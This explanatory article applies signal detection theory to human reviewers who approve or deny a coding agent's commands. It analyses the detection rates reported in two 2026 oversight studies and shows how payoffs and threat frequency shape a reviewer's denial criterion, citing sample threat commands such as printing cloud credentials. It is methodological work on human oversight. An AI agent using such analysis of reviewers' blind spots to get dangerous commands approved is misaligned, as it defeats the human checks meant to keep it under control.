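# How Payoffs in Human-Oversight Studies Shape the Detection Rates They Report

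## What a detection rate measures

In research on human oversight of AI, a detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that human reviewers deny. Two studies from August 2026 asked people to approve or deny the commands of a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and operates a computer to do so. The testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) caught about 14% of the dangerous commands, while the players in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* caught about two thirds.

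These two figures cannot establish that the players were better at recognising danger, though they may have been. The number of threats people catch depends on how well they can tell a dangerous command from a safe one and on how readily they deny a command when in doubt. That readiness can change with the consequences of each kind of mistake and how often threats appear. Since the 1950s, psychologists have used signal detection theory to measure the ability to tell the difference separately from the readiness to deny.

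### The approval task

A programmer gives a coding agent a task in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing test", and the agent carries it out by issuing commands to list files, install packages or delete folders. Someone may want to check the commands before they run. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for approval by default before running commands or modifying files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user reads a line of text and clicks approve or deny, often dozens of times a day.

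Some of these decisions are easy. In the scalex.dev study, a browser game, `git status` is a safe command that lists recently changed files, and `cat ~/.aws/credentials` is a threat because it prints the keys to a cloud account. Other commands are harder to judge. `rm -rf dist/` uses a notorious instruction for deleting files without confirmation, but here it only deletes the output of an earlier build, which is routine. `npm run analyze` looks routine, but it runs whatever script the project holds under that name, and in the game that script also sent data to an outside server.

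A threat is an action that the reviewer should deny. With two kinds of action and two possible answers, every decision has one of four outcomes. The usual names from signal detection theory are in brackets.

| | Reviewer denies | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Caught threat (hit) | Miss |
| **Safe action** | False denial (false alarm) | Correct approval (correct rejection) |

The bracketed names can be confusing because a "correct rejection" here is an approval. Researchers developed the theory for tasks in which people answered yes or no when asked whether a signal was present. In command approval the signal is danger, so denying a command counts as answering yes.

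Two rates summarize the table. The detection rate, H, is the share of threats that the reviewer denies. The false-denial rate, F, is the share of safe actions that the reviewer denies. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 threats and 80 safe actions, and denies 15 threats and 16 safe actions. Then H is 75% and F is 20%, even though more than half of the denials were mistaken. The miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct approvals is 1 − F, so neither adds information.

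A study that shows participants only threats can measure only H. An example from memory research in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why this is a problem. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and scores 100% by saying "yes, I saw this one" to every face. The participant may have an excellent memory, or may remember none of the faces and have a habit of saying yes. Only a test that mixes in new faces could distinguish the two.

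### Evidence of danger and the line for denial

Signal detection theory assumes that each command produces some amount of evidence of danger in the reviewer's mind, from none to overwhelming. In some fields the evidence is a recorded number. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a checklist. Usually, though, only the person making the judgement has access to the evidence, such as how familiar a face feels or how suspicious a command looks.

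The evidence varies even among commands of the same kind. Some threats are blatant and others look innocent, while some safe commands look alarming. The reviewer's attention also drifts, so the same command can seem more suspicious in the morning than in the afternoon. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the amount of evidence follows a bell curve for safe commands and another of the same width for threats, further to the right because threats look more dangerous on average. `rm -rf dist/` sits in the right-hand part of the safe curve and `npm run analyze` in the left-hand part of the threat curve. No reviewer can avoid every mistake where the two curves overlap.

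The reviewer draws a line somewhere on this scale and denies every command whose evidence falls to the right of it. The detection rate, H, is the share of the threat curve to the right of the line, and the false-denial rate, F, is the share of the safe curve there. Moving the line left catches more threats but also blocks more safe commands, and moving it right does the opposite. To raise H and lower F together, the reviewer has to reduce the overlap between the curves by knowing more about commands, reading more carefully or having better information on the screen.

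Two numbers, sensitivity and the criterion, describe the curves and the line. Sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations (the standard measure of a bell curve's width). A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell threats from safe actions. The criterion, c, is the line's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks, in the same units. A positive c means that the reviewer requires more evidence than the midpoint provides before denying an action, and so denies fewer threats and fewer safe actions. A negative c means that the reviewer denies on weaker evidence.

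The two rates follow from these two numbers:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point x standard deviations from its peak. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. With zero at the midpoint, the threat curve peaks at d'/2, the safe curve peaks at −d'/2, and the line is at c. The threat peak is therefore d'/2 − c to the right of the line, so the share of threats beyond the line is Φ(d'/2 − c). In the same way, the share of safe actions beyond the line is Φ(−d'/2 − c).

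Anyone who has both rates can run the calculation backwards. The function z undoes Φ: it takes a share and returns the point on the scale, so z(84%) is about 1 and z(50%) is 0. Applying z to both formulas gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves the sensitivity, and adding them leaves minus twice the criterion:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

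In a spreadsheet, Φ(x) is NORM.S.DIST(x, TRUE) and z(p) is NORM.S.INV(p). The calculations can be checked against Stanislaw and Todorov's example, in which a d' of 2 and a c of −0.5 give a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. Some sources omit the minus sign in the formula for c. Without it, a cautious approver would be scored as indiscriminate, and vice versa.

### One reviewer, three detection rates

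A reviewer with a d' of 1.5 is fairly skilled and would pick out the threat about 86% of the time when shown one threat and one safe command side by side. The table holds this skill fixed and varies the criterion, c. At c = 1.5, the detection rate is Φ(0.75 − 1.5) = Φ(−0.75), or 23%, and the false-denial rate is Φ(−0.75 − 1.5) = Φ(−2.25), or 1%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Criterion (c) | Detection rate (H) | False-denial rate (F) |
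|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23% | 1% |
| 0 | 77% | 23% |
| −0.5 | 89% | 40% |

A journalist who saw only the middle column would report three different reviewers, one very poor, one decent and one very good, when all three are the same person.

Conversely, a detection rate of 23% is consistent with any level of skill, which matters more to someone reading a published rate. If the reviewer also denies 23% of safe commands, d' is 0 and the reviewer can't tell threats from safe commands. With a false-denial rate of 4%, d' is 1. With a false-denial rate of 0.3%, d' is 2, and the reviewer is rather good at recognising threats but denies only the most flagrant ones. Without the false-denial rate, a reader can infer very little about ability. A single reviewer with a d' of 1.5 could produce either of the two figures from August 2026, detecting 14% of threats while denying about one safe command in 200,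 or two thirds while denying about one in seven.

The percentage of correct decisions has the same problem. The encyclopedia compares two people taking the face test with old and new faces in equal numbers. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, while the other recognises 98% and wrongly claims 50%. Their scores are 84% and 74% correct, so the first looks like the better witness, but both have a d' of 2 and differ only in how readily they say yes.

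A detection rate that falls over time is also ambiguous. People watching for rare events catch fewer as a long session goes on, and researchers have usually attributed this to failing attention. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object that a falling detection rate cannot establish this, because it also falls when a reviewer becomes less willing to respond. Suppose the detection rate of the reviewer in the middle row of the table falls from 77% to 60%. If the criterion has risen to 0.5 and d' is unchanged, the false-denial rate drops from 23% to 11%, but if d' has fallen to 0.5 and the criterion is unchanged, it rises to 40%. The false-denial rate therefore distinguishes the two explanations, but only if it starts high enough for a drop to show. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms even in the first minute, so a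 change of criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

### The ROC curve

Each row of the table gives one point on a graph with the false-denial rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The three points are (1%, 23%), (23%, 77%) and (40%, 89%). Plotting the rates for every possible criterion gives a curve that runs from the bottom left corner, where the reviewer approves everything, to the top right, where the reviewer denies everything. This receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every pair of rates that a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 can achieve.

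A reviewer who cannot tell threats from safe actions moves along the straight diagonal, where H equals F. Greater skill puts the reviewer on a different curve, closer to the top left corner. At a false-denial rate of 23%, the detection rate is 23% for a d' of 0, 77% for a d' of 1.5 and 96% for a d' of 2.5. A reviewer whose willingness to deny changes but whose skill does not moves along the same curve.

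The curve also flattens as it rises. Lowering the criterion from 1.5 to 0 raises detection by more than 50 points and false denials by about 20, whereas lowering it further to −0.5 raises detection by 12 points and false denials by 17. Whether that last step is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common threats are, which together determine the optimal criterion.

These curves rest on the assumption of two bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal widths "particularly suspect", and researchers cannot check them in a study that collects only yes-or-no answers. Threats to a computer seem a likely case for unequal widths, since they range from crude to carefully disguised. If the widths differ, the d' from the formula will shift somewhat with the criterion even when the reviewer's ability has not changed. Asking people to rate their confidence,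 on a six-step scale for instance, gives five points on the curve instead of one and lets a researcher test the assumption.

### From radar screens to the oversight of AI

Signal detection theory grew out of radar and psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. During the Second World War, radar operators watched a line sweep round a circular screen and leave briefly glowing dots behind it. Many things could cause a dot, as Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* explains, so the operators had to decide which ones to report. The "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic" comes from this work. In psychophysics, Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly different each time a person lifts it, so an 18-gram weight will occasionally feel heavier than a 20-gram one. On this view, a person who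 makes a mistake may have judged correctly from a misleading sensation rather than guessed.

The psychologist John Swets took the idea from wartime radar experts and adapted it to human decisions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. He and Wilson Tanner set out the yes-or-no version in 1954. In 1966 he and David Green published *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which most later work builds on.

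Researchers soon applied the method well beyond faint lights and tones. Radiologists had been troubled since the 1940s to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, which turned out to be partly because they used different criteria. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, and that this discovery led to remedies that would not have worked if the inspectors had been losing their ability to see the faults.

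In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied signal detection theory to people who supervise AI. They argue that effective human oversight, which laws and guidelines in many countries call for in high-risk settings, depends on people reliably detecting errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well people can detect these errors. Response bias, their term for what the criterion captures, is the tendency to report an error given the evidence a person perceives. The task, the system and the person can each affect either one.

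Inaccuracy fits the scheme easily, but unfairness takes an extra step because someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count an output as an error. Command approval has a milder version of this problem. Readers of the scalex.dev study argued over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints a personal settings file, because many developers keep no secrets in that file while others keep their access keys there. The study's designer must put such a command in one row of the table or the other, and the choice changes both rates.

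A recent experiment suggests that an AI system can easily move the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the help included a recommendation, people said yes on less evidence, with a criterion between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than that of people who worked alone. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups. For the reviewer in the worked example, a drop of 0.34 from the midpoint would raise the detection rate from 77% to 86% and the false-denial rate from 23% to 34%, with no gain in skill. Word puzzles are not very similar to security decisions, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that sensitivity was equal, but the experiment shows why a study should report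 both sensitivity and the criterion.

Oversight also requires intervening effectively once someone has found an error, which Langer and colleagues distinguish from detecting it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops this distinction. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather cues until the evidence seems to warrant action. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be available without taking too much time or effort. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes knowing what to do from having the power to do it, and gives the example of a stop button that does not work.

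In an approval prompt, a single click reflects both whether the reviewer noticed a problem and whether they chose to act on it. A reviewer who thinks a command looks wrong may still approve it because they expect that denying it will hold up the work. The study then records a miss, as it would for a reviewer who noticed nothing.

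## Working out the best criterion from costs and threat frequency

When a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 lowers the criterion from 0 to −0.5, the detection rate rises by 12 percentage points and the false-denial rate by 17. Suppose 34 of every 100 commands are threats, roughly the share in the scalex.dev game. The reviewer then catches about 4 more threats and blocks 11 or 12 more safe commands, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 3 times as bad as a false denial. If only 2 commands in 100 are threats, the same change blocks about 70 more safe commands for each extra threat caught, so a miss would have to be about 70 times as bad for the change to be worthwhile.

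At the optimal criterion, a shift in either direction would not increase the expected payoff. Michael Landy's chapter *Signal Detection Theory* derives this criterion by comparing a person's expected gain from each answer.

### The rule for a single command

The expected payoff of an answer is the average amount that a reviewer would gain by giving it many times in the same situation. Suppose the reviewer has looked at a command and there is now a probability q that it is a threat. Denying it produces a caught threat with probability q and a false denial with probability 1 − q. Approving it produces a miss with probability q and a correct approval with probability 1 − q. Writing the name of each outcome for its payoff:

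Expected payoff of denying = q × (caught threat) + (1 − q) × (false denial)

Expected payoff of approving = q × (miss) + (1 − q) × (correct approval)

The reviewer should deny when the first amount is larger. Collecting the terms for threats on the left and those for safe commands on the right gives:

q × (caught threat − miss) > (1 − q) × (correct approval − false denial)

The left side is the gain from denying a threat, multiplied by the probability that the command is a threat. The right side is the loss from denying a safe command, multiplied by the probability that the command is safe. The bracketed differences are the cost of a miss and the cost of a false denial, each measured against the correct decision. The cost ratio is the first divided by the second.

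The reviewer should therefore deny when the odds of a threat, q/(1 − q), are greater than 1 divided by the cost ratio. If both mistakes cost the same, the reviewer should deny any command that is more likely than not to be a threat. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false denial, the reviewer should deny at any probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold falls to about 2%.

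Payoffs affect the best criterion only through the differences between them. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a commuter who looks at the morning sky and decides whether to cycle or drive. The right choice earns 100 points and the wrong one loses 50, so either mistake leaves the commuter 150 points worse off. A commuter who earned 150 points for the right choice and nothing for the wrong one would face the same decision. Likewise, paying participants a dollar for each threat they catch sets the same cost of a miss as fining them a dollar for each threat they miss. People may not treat the two as equal, since losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Lynn and colleagues suggest replacing the stated payoffs in the calculation with the values people place on them.

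### What the evidence adds

The probability q depends on how common threats are and how this particular command looks. The odds of a threat before seeing the command are p/(1 − p), where p is the threat frequency. The likelihood ratio is the height of the threat curve at the command's level of evidence divided by the height of the safe curve at the same level. It measures how many times more often threats look like this than safe commands do. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the command, q/(1 − q).

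At a threat frequency of 2%, for example, the odds that a command is a threat start at 1 to 49. If the command has a suspicious feature that is 10 times as common among threats as among safe commands, the odds rise to 10 to 49, or a probability of 17%, so the command is still probably safe.

Putting these odds into the rule and moving everything except the likelihood ratio to the right gives the optimal rule. Deny when the likelihood ratio exceeds β (beta), where:

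β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(correct approval − false denial)/(caught threat − miss)]

The first bracket is the number of safe commands per threat. The second is 1 divided by the cost ratio, which is the number of false denials that are as bad as one miss. β is therefore higher when threats are rarer and lower when misses are worse relative to false denials. The same formula appears in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), where the decision is whether to fire on a possible target.

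The two brackets often move β in opposite directions. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means an annoyed passenger and a miss could mean a hijacking. These costs are a reason to search a bag on slight evidence, but the rarity of weapons is a reason to let it through. With one threat in 50 bags, a cost ratio of 49 exactly cancels the effect of rarity, so β is 1.

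### From the likelihood ratio to the criterion

The remaining step is to turn β into a position on the scale of evidence. The height of a bell curve at a distance t from its peak is proportional to e^(−t²/2), where e is about 2.718. The threat and safe curves peak at d'/2 and −d'/2, so the likelihood ratio at a point x on the scale is:

e^(−(x − d'/2)²/2) ÷ e^(−(x + d'/2)²/2)

Dividing one power of e by another means subtracting the exponents. When we expand the squares, the x² and d'² terms cancel, leaving e^(d'x). This likelihood ratio is 1 at the midpoint, where the curves have the same height, and rises steadily to the right. A single line on the scale is therefore enough to separate the commands the reviewer should deny from those the reviewer should approve.

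The optimal line is at the point c where the likelihood ratio equals β, so e^(d'c) = β. Taking the natural logarithm (ln), which undoes the power of e, gives d'c = ln β, and dividing by d' gives:

c = ln β / d'

When β is 1, its logarithm is 0, so the best criterion is at the midpoint. When β is above 1, the best criterion is positive. In a spreadsheet, the formula is LN(beta)/d. Landy measures the criterion from the peak of the safe curve instead of the midpoint, so his formula has an extra d'/2. Mixing the two conventions misplaces the criterion by 0.75 for a reviewer with a d' of 1.5.

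*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* describes the best criterion as the point where two rescaled curves cross. In the approval task, one is the threat curve, with its height multiplied by the threat frequency and the cost of a miss. The other is the safe curve, with its height multiplied by the frequency of safe commands and the cost of a false denial. On the ROC graph, β is the slope of the curve at the optimal point, according to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020). A β of 49 puts this point near the bottom left corner, where the detection rate rises 49 times as fast as the false-denial rate.

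The formula for c holds only when the two curves have equal width, but the rule about the likelihood ratio holds either way. If threats vary more than safe commands, the threat curve is wider and the likelihood ratio no longer rises steadily along the scale, so a researcher must find the best criterion numerically.

### One level of ability under four sets of rules

The table applies the formulas to a reviewer whose d' is 1.5 in every row. In the first row, 34% of commands are threats and both mistakes cost the same, so β is 66/34, or 1.94. Its logarithm is 0.66, and dividing by 1.5 gives a criterion of 0.44. The detection rate is then Φ(0.75 − 0.44) = Φ(0.31), or 62%, and the false-denial rate is Φ(−0.75 − 0.44) = Φ(−1.19), or 12%.

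| Threat frequency (p) | Cost ratio | β | Optimal criterion (c) | Detection rate (H) | False-denial rate (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1 | 1.94 | 0.44 | 62% | 12% |
| 34% | 10 | 0.19 | −1.09 | 97% | 63% |
| 2% | 1 | 49 | 2.59 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 78% | 23% |

For a reviewer of fixed ability, the detection rate at the best criterion can range from 3% to 97%, depending on costs and threat frequency. It is 62% when the threat frequency is 34% and a miss is as costly as a false alarm. Making a miss 10 times as costly raises the rate to 97%, but the reviewer should then block most safe commands too. If the costs stay equal and the threat frequency falls to 2%, the rate drops to 3%.

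The 3% detection rate keeps the total number of mistakes low, even though it looks like negligence. In 1,000 commands there are 20 threats and 980 safe commands. A reviewer at the optimal criterion misses about 19 threats and has a less than 50% chance of blocking any safe commands, for an average of just under 20 mistakes. A more vigilant reviewer who sets the criterion at the midpoint misses only 4 or 5 threats but blocks about 222 safe commands. If reviewers lose one point per mistake, the vigilant reviewer loses more than 11 times as many points.

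If the penalty for a miss is 50 points instead, the vigilant reviewer loses about 450 points. Catching only 3% was the best behaviour under the other scoring rule, but here it loses about 970 points, only slightly less than the 1,000 lost by approving everything.

Ability still matters, partly because the formula divides by d', so a less able reviewer should move the line further from the midpoint. Under the first row's rules, a reviewer with a d' of 0.5 should catch only 14% of threats and deny 6% of safe commands. Under the third row's rules, a reviewer with a d' of 3 should catch 58% of threats. A low detection rate can therefore be the best available response and also reflect poor ability. The formula treats d' as fixed, although reviewers may be able to raise it by spending time on each prompt.

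### When the best policy is to ignore the evidence

Some payoffs make the reviewer's judgement irrelevant. Suppose that the reviewer is never penalized for approving a command, even a dangerous one, but loses a minute with every denial because the agent has to find another way to do its task. The best policy is then to approve everything, even a command that the reviewer knows would wipe the disk. Both the detection rate and the false-denial rate are 0%, whatever the reviewer's ability.

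The formula for β doesn't apply directly here because it assumes that catching a threat has a higher payoff than missing one, and in this case the payoff is a minute lower. Comparing the expected payoffs shows that denying is worse than approving for every value of q, so the best policy is to approve everything. If catching a threat and missing one have the same payoff, but a false denial still reduces the payoff, β is infinite and the best policy is again to approve everything.

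Suppose the study penalizes only misses. A correct approval then has the same payoff as a false denial, so the second bracket in the formula and β are both 0. Any chance of a threat justifies a denial, so the best policy is to deny everything, which produces detection and false-denial rates of 100%.

An early version of the scalex.dev game came close to this. In Wirbelwind's *Continue?* (2026), the forum thread where the game's creator introduced it, a player reported that denying every request as fast as possible earned a "security-conscious engineer" badge and a perfect score for requests processed. The game showed a notice about blocking too much, but near the bottom of a screen that otherwise looked like a win. The creator replied that this strategy now worked less well and earned the title "Human Bottleneck". Another player reported finishing in the top 18% after denying everything that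 did not look safe at a glance.

The published results show how such strategies affect a detection rate. According to scalex.dev, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. At the other extreme, 7% approved every prompt. The final rules deducted points both for approving threats and for blocking safe commands, so both extremes lost points. Players may have had reasons other than their score for choosing them.

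A reviewer who can't tell threats from safe commands (d' = 0) should also treat every prompt the same way, because a command's appearance doesn't change their estimate of the odds that it is a threat. They should approve everything if β is above 1 and deny everything if it is below 1. With equal costs and a threat frequency of 2%, for instance, this reviewer should approve every command, and will agree with the 3% reviewer on almost every decision.

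### Costs other than money

The four payoffs in the formula can be in any unit, as long as they all use the same one. Landy allows for "psychological utility" as well as money, and Lynn and colleagues use points to represent something like enjoyment. *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model* applies the same rule to tinnitus patients, using the benefits and costs of health decisions instead of money. Hanover College's tutorial uses cents because money has a fairly precise value, which makes the effect of payoffs easier to see.

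Researchers can put everyday consequences into a common unit by asking what a person would give up to avoid them. Suppose a false denial holds up a programmer's work for two minutes, and the programmer would spend two minutes to avoid the embarrassment of approving something dangerous. The cost ratio is then 1. Gaube and colleagues list several costs of intervening, including mental effort, time, delay and damage to reputation. They also argue that the perceived costs of errors and interventions influence how overseers interpret what they see.

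The scalex.dev game also penalized mistakes in a less obvious way, by freezing the screen for a couple of seconds. Players made about ten decisions in a 60-second game, or one every six seconds, so a two-second freeze took away the time for about a third of a decision and whatever points they would have earned from it.

Adding the same penalty to both kinds of mistake moves the cost ratio closer to 1. If a game takes 10 points for a miss and 1 for a false denial, then adds a freeze equivalent to losing 2 points after either, the total costs are 12 and 3, so the cost ratio is 4, not 10. With 34% threats and a d' of 1.5, this lowers an optimal player's detection rate from 97% to 89% and their false-denial rate from 63% to 39%. A researcher who used only the points table would therefore predict rates that are too high for that player.

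Participants' beliefs about what the experimenter wants also belong in the payoff matrix. Someone who believes that a study is about finishing a programming task may see each denial as a failure to cooperate, and so give more weight to false denials. Participants who think it is about security may give more weight to misses, because they feel that missing a threat would disappoint the researchers. Even a study that pays a flat fee and keeps no score therefore has a payoff matrix, but the participants supply it and the researcher doesn't know what it is.

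The reviewer's costs can also differ from those of the organisation that relies on the review. The ResQu paper notes that system designers and operators may value the same outcomes differently. A company might lose 1,000 times as much from a stolen password as from a blocked command, while the employee who clicks the button bears little of that loss but all of the delay when a command is blocked. At a threat frequency of 2%, the company would want a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 to catch 99.7% of threats, which means denying about 90% of safe commands. The agent would then get very little done, so besides a stricter reviewer, the company would need better detection or an agent with less dangerous access.

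### Whether a low rate was the best response

A participant can therefore have a low detection rate because they are responding correctly to the study's rules. A participant who wants the best outcome will deny very few commands if threats are rare, missing one has little consequence for them, and denials are a nuisance. Their detection rate reflects the rules at least as much as the person, and the same participant might catch most threats at work, where a miss could expose a customer's data.

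A low detection rate was not necessarily the best response. The reviewer may have been inattentive, clicked out of habit or misjudged how common threats were. According to Landy, people in experiments typically move the criterion in the right direction but not all the way to the value the formula gives.

Each session in Anthropic's study contained one planted threat, so threats made up less than 2% of the prompts in sessions with more than 50 prompts. At a threat frequency of 2%, the study's detection rate of about 14% would be optimal for a tester with a d' of 1.5 if a miss cost about 3 times as much as a false denial. A miss would have to cost about 25 times as much for a tester with a d' of 0.5, and only about a seventh as much for one with a d' of 2.5.

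Anthropic does not report what consequences either mistake had for the testers, so there is no way to choose among these possibilities or rule them all out. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where approving the planted command never ran anything dangerous, which suggests that misses had minor consequences. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have cared a good deal about not looking careless. They also did not know how often to expect a threat. A tester who expected one prompt in 1,000 to be dangerous would have had reason to set the criterion much further to the right than one who expected one in 50.

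With the false-denial rate as well, a researcher could calculate the tester's d' and criterion, but could not tell whether the criterion was optimal. For any criterion and any d' above 0, some cost ratio makes that criterion the best one, so anyone can defend a low detection rate by supposing that misses carried a small penalty. To test that explanation, a researcher has to establish the payoffs and the expected threat frequency independently of the tester's answers, then check whether the criterion matches the one the formula gives.

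## Checking whether people follow the payoffs

Since the 1950s, psychologists have paid people according to a known payoff matrix and compared the criterion they use with the optimal one. People usually shift their criterion toward the optimum, but not far enough. Researchers call this conservative criterion placement, where "conservative" means close to the midpoint. In some papers, "conservative" also describes a person who is reluctant to say yes.

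### How far the criterion moves

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, tested payoffs and frequencies on the same people. They showed 319 participants two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and asked which had more. On some trials, a correct answer earned 3 points for one side and 1 point for the other. On others, every correct answer earned 1 point, but a message said that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Participants lost no points for wrong answers and got no feedback on individual answers. Their total points determined a bonus at the end.

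A payoff ratio of 3 to 1 and odds of 3 to 1 have the same effect on β, so they put the optimal criterion the same distance from the midpoint. The table gives median distances, and the ranges cover trials that favoured the left or the right. The optimal values differ between rows because d' differed.

| What favoured one side | When participants learned of it | Actual distance | Optimal distance | Share of the optimal distance |
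|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, 3 to 1 | Before the dots | 0.19–0.23 | 0.67–0.69 | 28–34% |
| Payoffs, 3 to 1 | After the dots | 0.23–0.30 | 0.73–0.74 | 31–41% |
| Odds, 3 to 1 | Before the dots | 0.55–0.58 | 0.76–0.79 | 70–76% |
| Odds, 3 to 1 | After the dots | 0.67–0.75 | 0.91–0.95 | 74–79% |

Unequal payoffs moved the criterion about a third of the way to the optimum. Unequal odds moved it about three quarters of the way to the optimum for the odds stated in the message, but those odds were wrong. The favoured side was correct on only 66% of trials, which is odds of about 2 to 1, so participants actually moved the criterion slightly too far. They seem to have relied on the message, and without feedback they had little chance to discover the error.

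These participants had a d' of about 1.5, like the reviewer in the worked example, who catches 77% of threats and blocks 23% of safe commands with the criterion at the midpoint. If the penalty for a miss then becomes three times the penalty for a false denial, a reviewer who follows the formula would catch 93% and block 49%. A reviewer who moved the criterion only as far as Zheng's participants did for unequal payoffs would catch 83% to 85% and block 29% to 33%.

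Earlier experiments suggest the same. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) describes studies by David Green (1960) and by John Swets and two colleagues (1961) in which people tried to detect faint signals. Participants' criteria departed from the optimum in the direction that made them give the two answers about equally often. Green and Swets's 1966 book summarised evidence that d' stays the same when payoffs change, although a 1970 experiment by Calfee found an effect on d'.

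When signals are faint, the experimenter can't see the evidence. Healy and Kubovy (1977), in *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, avoided this problem by using numbers. They showed people a five-digit number that represented someone's height and asked whether the person was a man or a woman. When they changed the proportions of men and women, people moved their cutoff in the direction the theory predicts. Healy and Kubovy used the task again in 1981 and varied payoffs as well as proportions. People's cutoffs fell between the midpoint and the optimum in both cases, but were closer to the optimum when the proportions changed than when the payoffs did.

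Not every experiment finds a shortfall. *Overestimation of base-rate differences in complex perceptual categories* (Maddox and Bohil, 1998) used categories that no straight line could separate, and found that people tended to act as though the difference in frequency was larger than it was. How people learn a frequency also matters. People often make too little use of a frequency that is simply stated in writing, according to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, but several studies have found that they respond to frequencies they experience directly.

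### Why people stop short

One explanation is that people misjudge probabilities. Kubovy considered an observer who knows that a signal is present on 25% of trials and faces equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, but draws overly extreme conclusions from the evidence. In the approval task, suppose a quarter of commands are threats and a certain feature is twice as common in threats as in safe commands. The odds that a command with this feature is a threat are 2 to 3, a 40% probability, so the reviewer should approve it. A reviewer who thinks the feature is four times as common in threats will put the odds at 4 to 3, a 57% probability, and deny it. This reviewer's criterion is too close to the midpoint because they overestimate how strongly the feature indicates a threat.

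People may also misjudge the value of money and the chance of winning it. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested this by first asking people to choose between lotteries with prizes of up to $50. Each person's choices revealed how much weight they gave to different probabilities and amounts. The same people then looked for a faint pattern on the left or right of a screen, while the researchers varied the rewards and the probability of each side. People's criteria were not close to the optimum, even when the researchers recalculated it with each person's own weights. How steeply a person's expected gain rose as the criterion moved away from the midpoint predicted their criteria better. People seem to start at the midpoint and move further when the first steps look more profitable.

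Another explanation is that people want to be right as well as paid. This would explain why they adjust less to payoffs than to frequencies. Overconfidence in the evidence cannot explain that difference, since it should weaken both adjustments equally. For a person with a d' of 1.5 in Zheng's task, a criterion at the midpoint gives 77% correct answers. When one side is three times as likely, moving to the optimal criterion earns more and raises accuracy to 82%. When the sides are equally likely but one pays three times as much, moving to the optimal criterion also earns more but lowers accuracy to 72%. Someone who dislikes being wrong will therefore stop short of the optimal criterion in the second case.

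Feedback could weaken this reluctance. In *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*, Maddox and Bohil varied the feedback people received as they learned to classify things under unequal payoffs. One form of feedback shows people what a player with the best possible criterion would have earned on the same trial, showing that even the best player gives wrong answers.

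People may also pay little attention to the payoff matrix when they set the criterion. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people estimate the weakest and strongest evidence they are likely to meet and set the criterion somewhere in between. If reviewers do this, adding a few outrageous commands to a study could make them less likely to flag subtle threats, even if the payoffs stay the same.

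### The flat payoff curve

Even a person who cares only about money has little reason to find the exact optimal criterion. Winterfeldt and Edwards plotted expected payoff against the criterion and found that the curve is nearly flat around its peak. They put the loss from a criterion one standard deviation from the optimum at about 10% or less when both mistakes cost the same and both kinds of item are equally common. For a d' of 1.5 the loss works out at about 12%, but if a reviewer makes this error by raising the criterion from 0 to 1, the detection rate falls from 77% to 40%.

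By the same calculation, participants lost little by stopping short of the optimum under Zheng's unequal payoffs. A participant with a d' of 1.5 would average 1.55 points per trial at the midpoint and 1.65 at the optimum. Moving a third of the way, as people typically did, would earn about 1.61, or 97% of the maximum. The remaining 3% would be hard to notice even with feedback after every trial.

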